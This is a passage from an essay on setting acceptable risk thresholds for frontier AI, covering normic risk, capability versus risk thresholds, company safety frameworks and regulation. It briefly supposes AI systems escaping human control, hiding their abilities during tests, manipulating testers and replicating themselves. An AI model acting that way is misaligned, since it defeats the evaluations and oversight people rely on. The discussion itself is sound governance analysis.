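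The normic risk that an AI will escape human control depends on why it would escape. If Häggström is right that powerful AI may well develop harmful goals unless someone prevents it, such goals would need little explanation beyond the decision to build the AI without a way to prevent them. A company that built it would impose a high normic risk on everyone, even if the probability of escape were low. If harmful goals would arise only through a rare fault in training, the normic risk would be much lower. The test doesn't resolve this disagreement, but it shifts the argument from probabilities to how training works, which researchers can study.

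The knowledge rule seems harder for developers to satisfy. Anyone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI development ends in catastrophe doesn't *know* that it won't. A developer might still know that its current model can't cause one, like the driver who knows only that today's trip is safe. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model released in 2023, concluded only that it was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, which is weaker than a claim to know that it wasn't.

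Häggström gives three reasons to think that testing can't provide such knowledge. Testers can try only a small share of the situations a model will meet. A clever enough model could hide its abilities during the tests. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe, which is a risk if it is good at manipulating people. The first reason applies to nearly any product, yet people can still know that a car's brakes work. The second is specific to AI, because brakes don't behave differently during an inspection.

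His example is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Before the test, three physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but wrote that further work was "highly desirable", and the project went ahead. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Under the knowledge rule, the people in charge still needed a justification for the test, because they didn't know this at the time.

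Hansson's fair system of risk-taking gives a third kind of test. Unlike drivers, most people exposed to the risk from frontier AI impose no similar risk in return. The experts surveyed for MIT thought AI users and the public were most vulnerable, while developers and governments were most responsible for reducing the risks. Users do get some benefits in return, and future benefits could be much larger. The system would be fair only if those benefits reached the people at risk and no comparable system with more safeguards were available.

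### Capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds

In practice, companies and governments mostly avoid naming an acceptable probability. Koessler and colleagues, who proposed explicit risk thresholds for frontier AI in 2024, distinguish them from two other sorts of limit:

- **Compute thresholds** concern how much computation a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
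- **Capability thresholds** concern what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. When a model reaches one, the developer has to add safeguards or stop.
- **Risk thresholds** concern the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a system must not raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

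Computation is easy to measure but tells little about danger. Risk is what matters but is hardest to estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend combining risk and capability thresholds:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Model the ways in which an AI system could cause the harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards.
4. Make that capability the trigger for the safeguards.

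They think that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They also worry that a company that has to stay below a limit will produce artificially low estimates. These are good reasons for caution, but the third step in setting a capability threshold requires the same uncertain estimate, only earlier. If a company skips that step, its thresholds may permit a high risk in biology and a low one in cybersecurity without anybody noticing.

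At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for errors and settling for "good, not perfect" thresholds. It also counts large-scale discrimination and unwelcome changes in social values as possible intolerable risks. Including these harms is sensible if thresholds can be stated in words, but it makes a single numerical scale much harder to construct.

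*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the companies have kept their promise. It scores the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores range from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. These scores reflect what companies promised on paper, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

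None of the 12 stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. Several defined the severity. OpenAI counted the death or serious injury of thousands of people as severe harm, and xAI set a cutoff at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. Neither said what probability of such harm it would accept, which is the *t* in the High Risk Thesis. Google DeepMind gave no acceptance criteria for the risk that its models pursue the wrong goals, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

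Companies also often measure a model's risk relative to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. A baseline makes sense for cyberattacks, which happened before AI, because a developer is responsible only for the risk it adds. But a moving baseline can let risk accumulate. If every model may be 10 percent riskier than the last, the 25th successor can be more than ten times as risky as the original without any release breaking the rule.

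A relative limit can rise as the risks it is compared with rise, whereas HSE's limit stays at 1 in 10,000 a year however dangerous the neighbouring plants become. Ziosi and colleagues compare this gradual rise to the slow boiling of a frog.

Regulators have not set a numerical threshold either. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to estimate risks, apply acceptance criteria and include a safety margin. But Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies can express an estimate as a percentage, as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Giving a rating can be more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody can support. However, "unlikely" could describe both a 1 in 10 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Those chances differ by a factor of 1,000, which is more than the gap between HSE's upper and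 broadly acceptable limits.

A company can also make a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. It might argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would stop it from causing harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Häggström wants, and gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. A safety case still needs a standard for acceptable risk, and a company that both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it has an obvious conflict of interest.

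In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate source of risk thresholds for AI too. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, arguing that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can settle the question. Regulators could often base earlier limits on accident records and on risks that people already accepted. Some new uses of AI have no accident record and no agreed level of acceptable risk, so the public would have to choose a limit before experiencing the risk.
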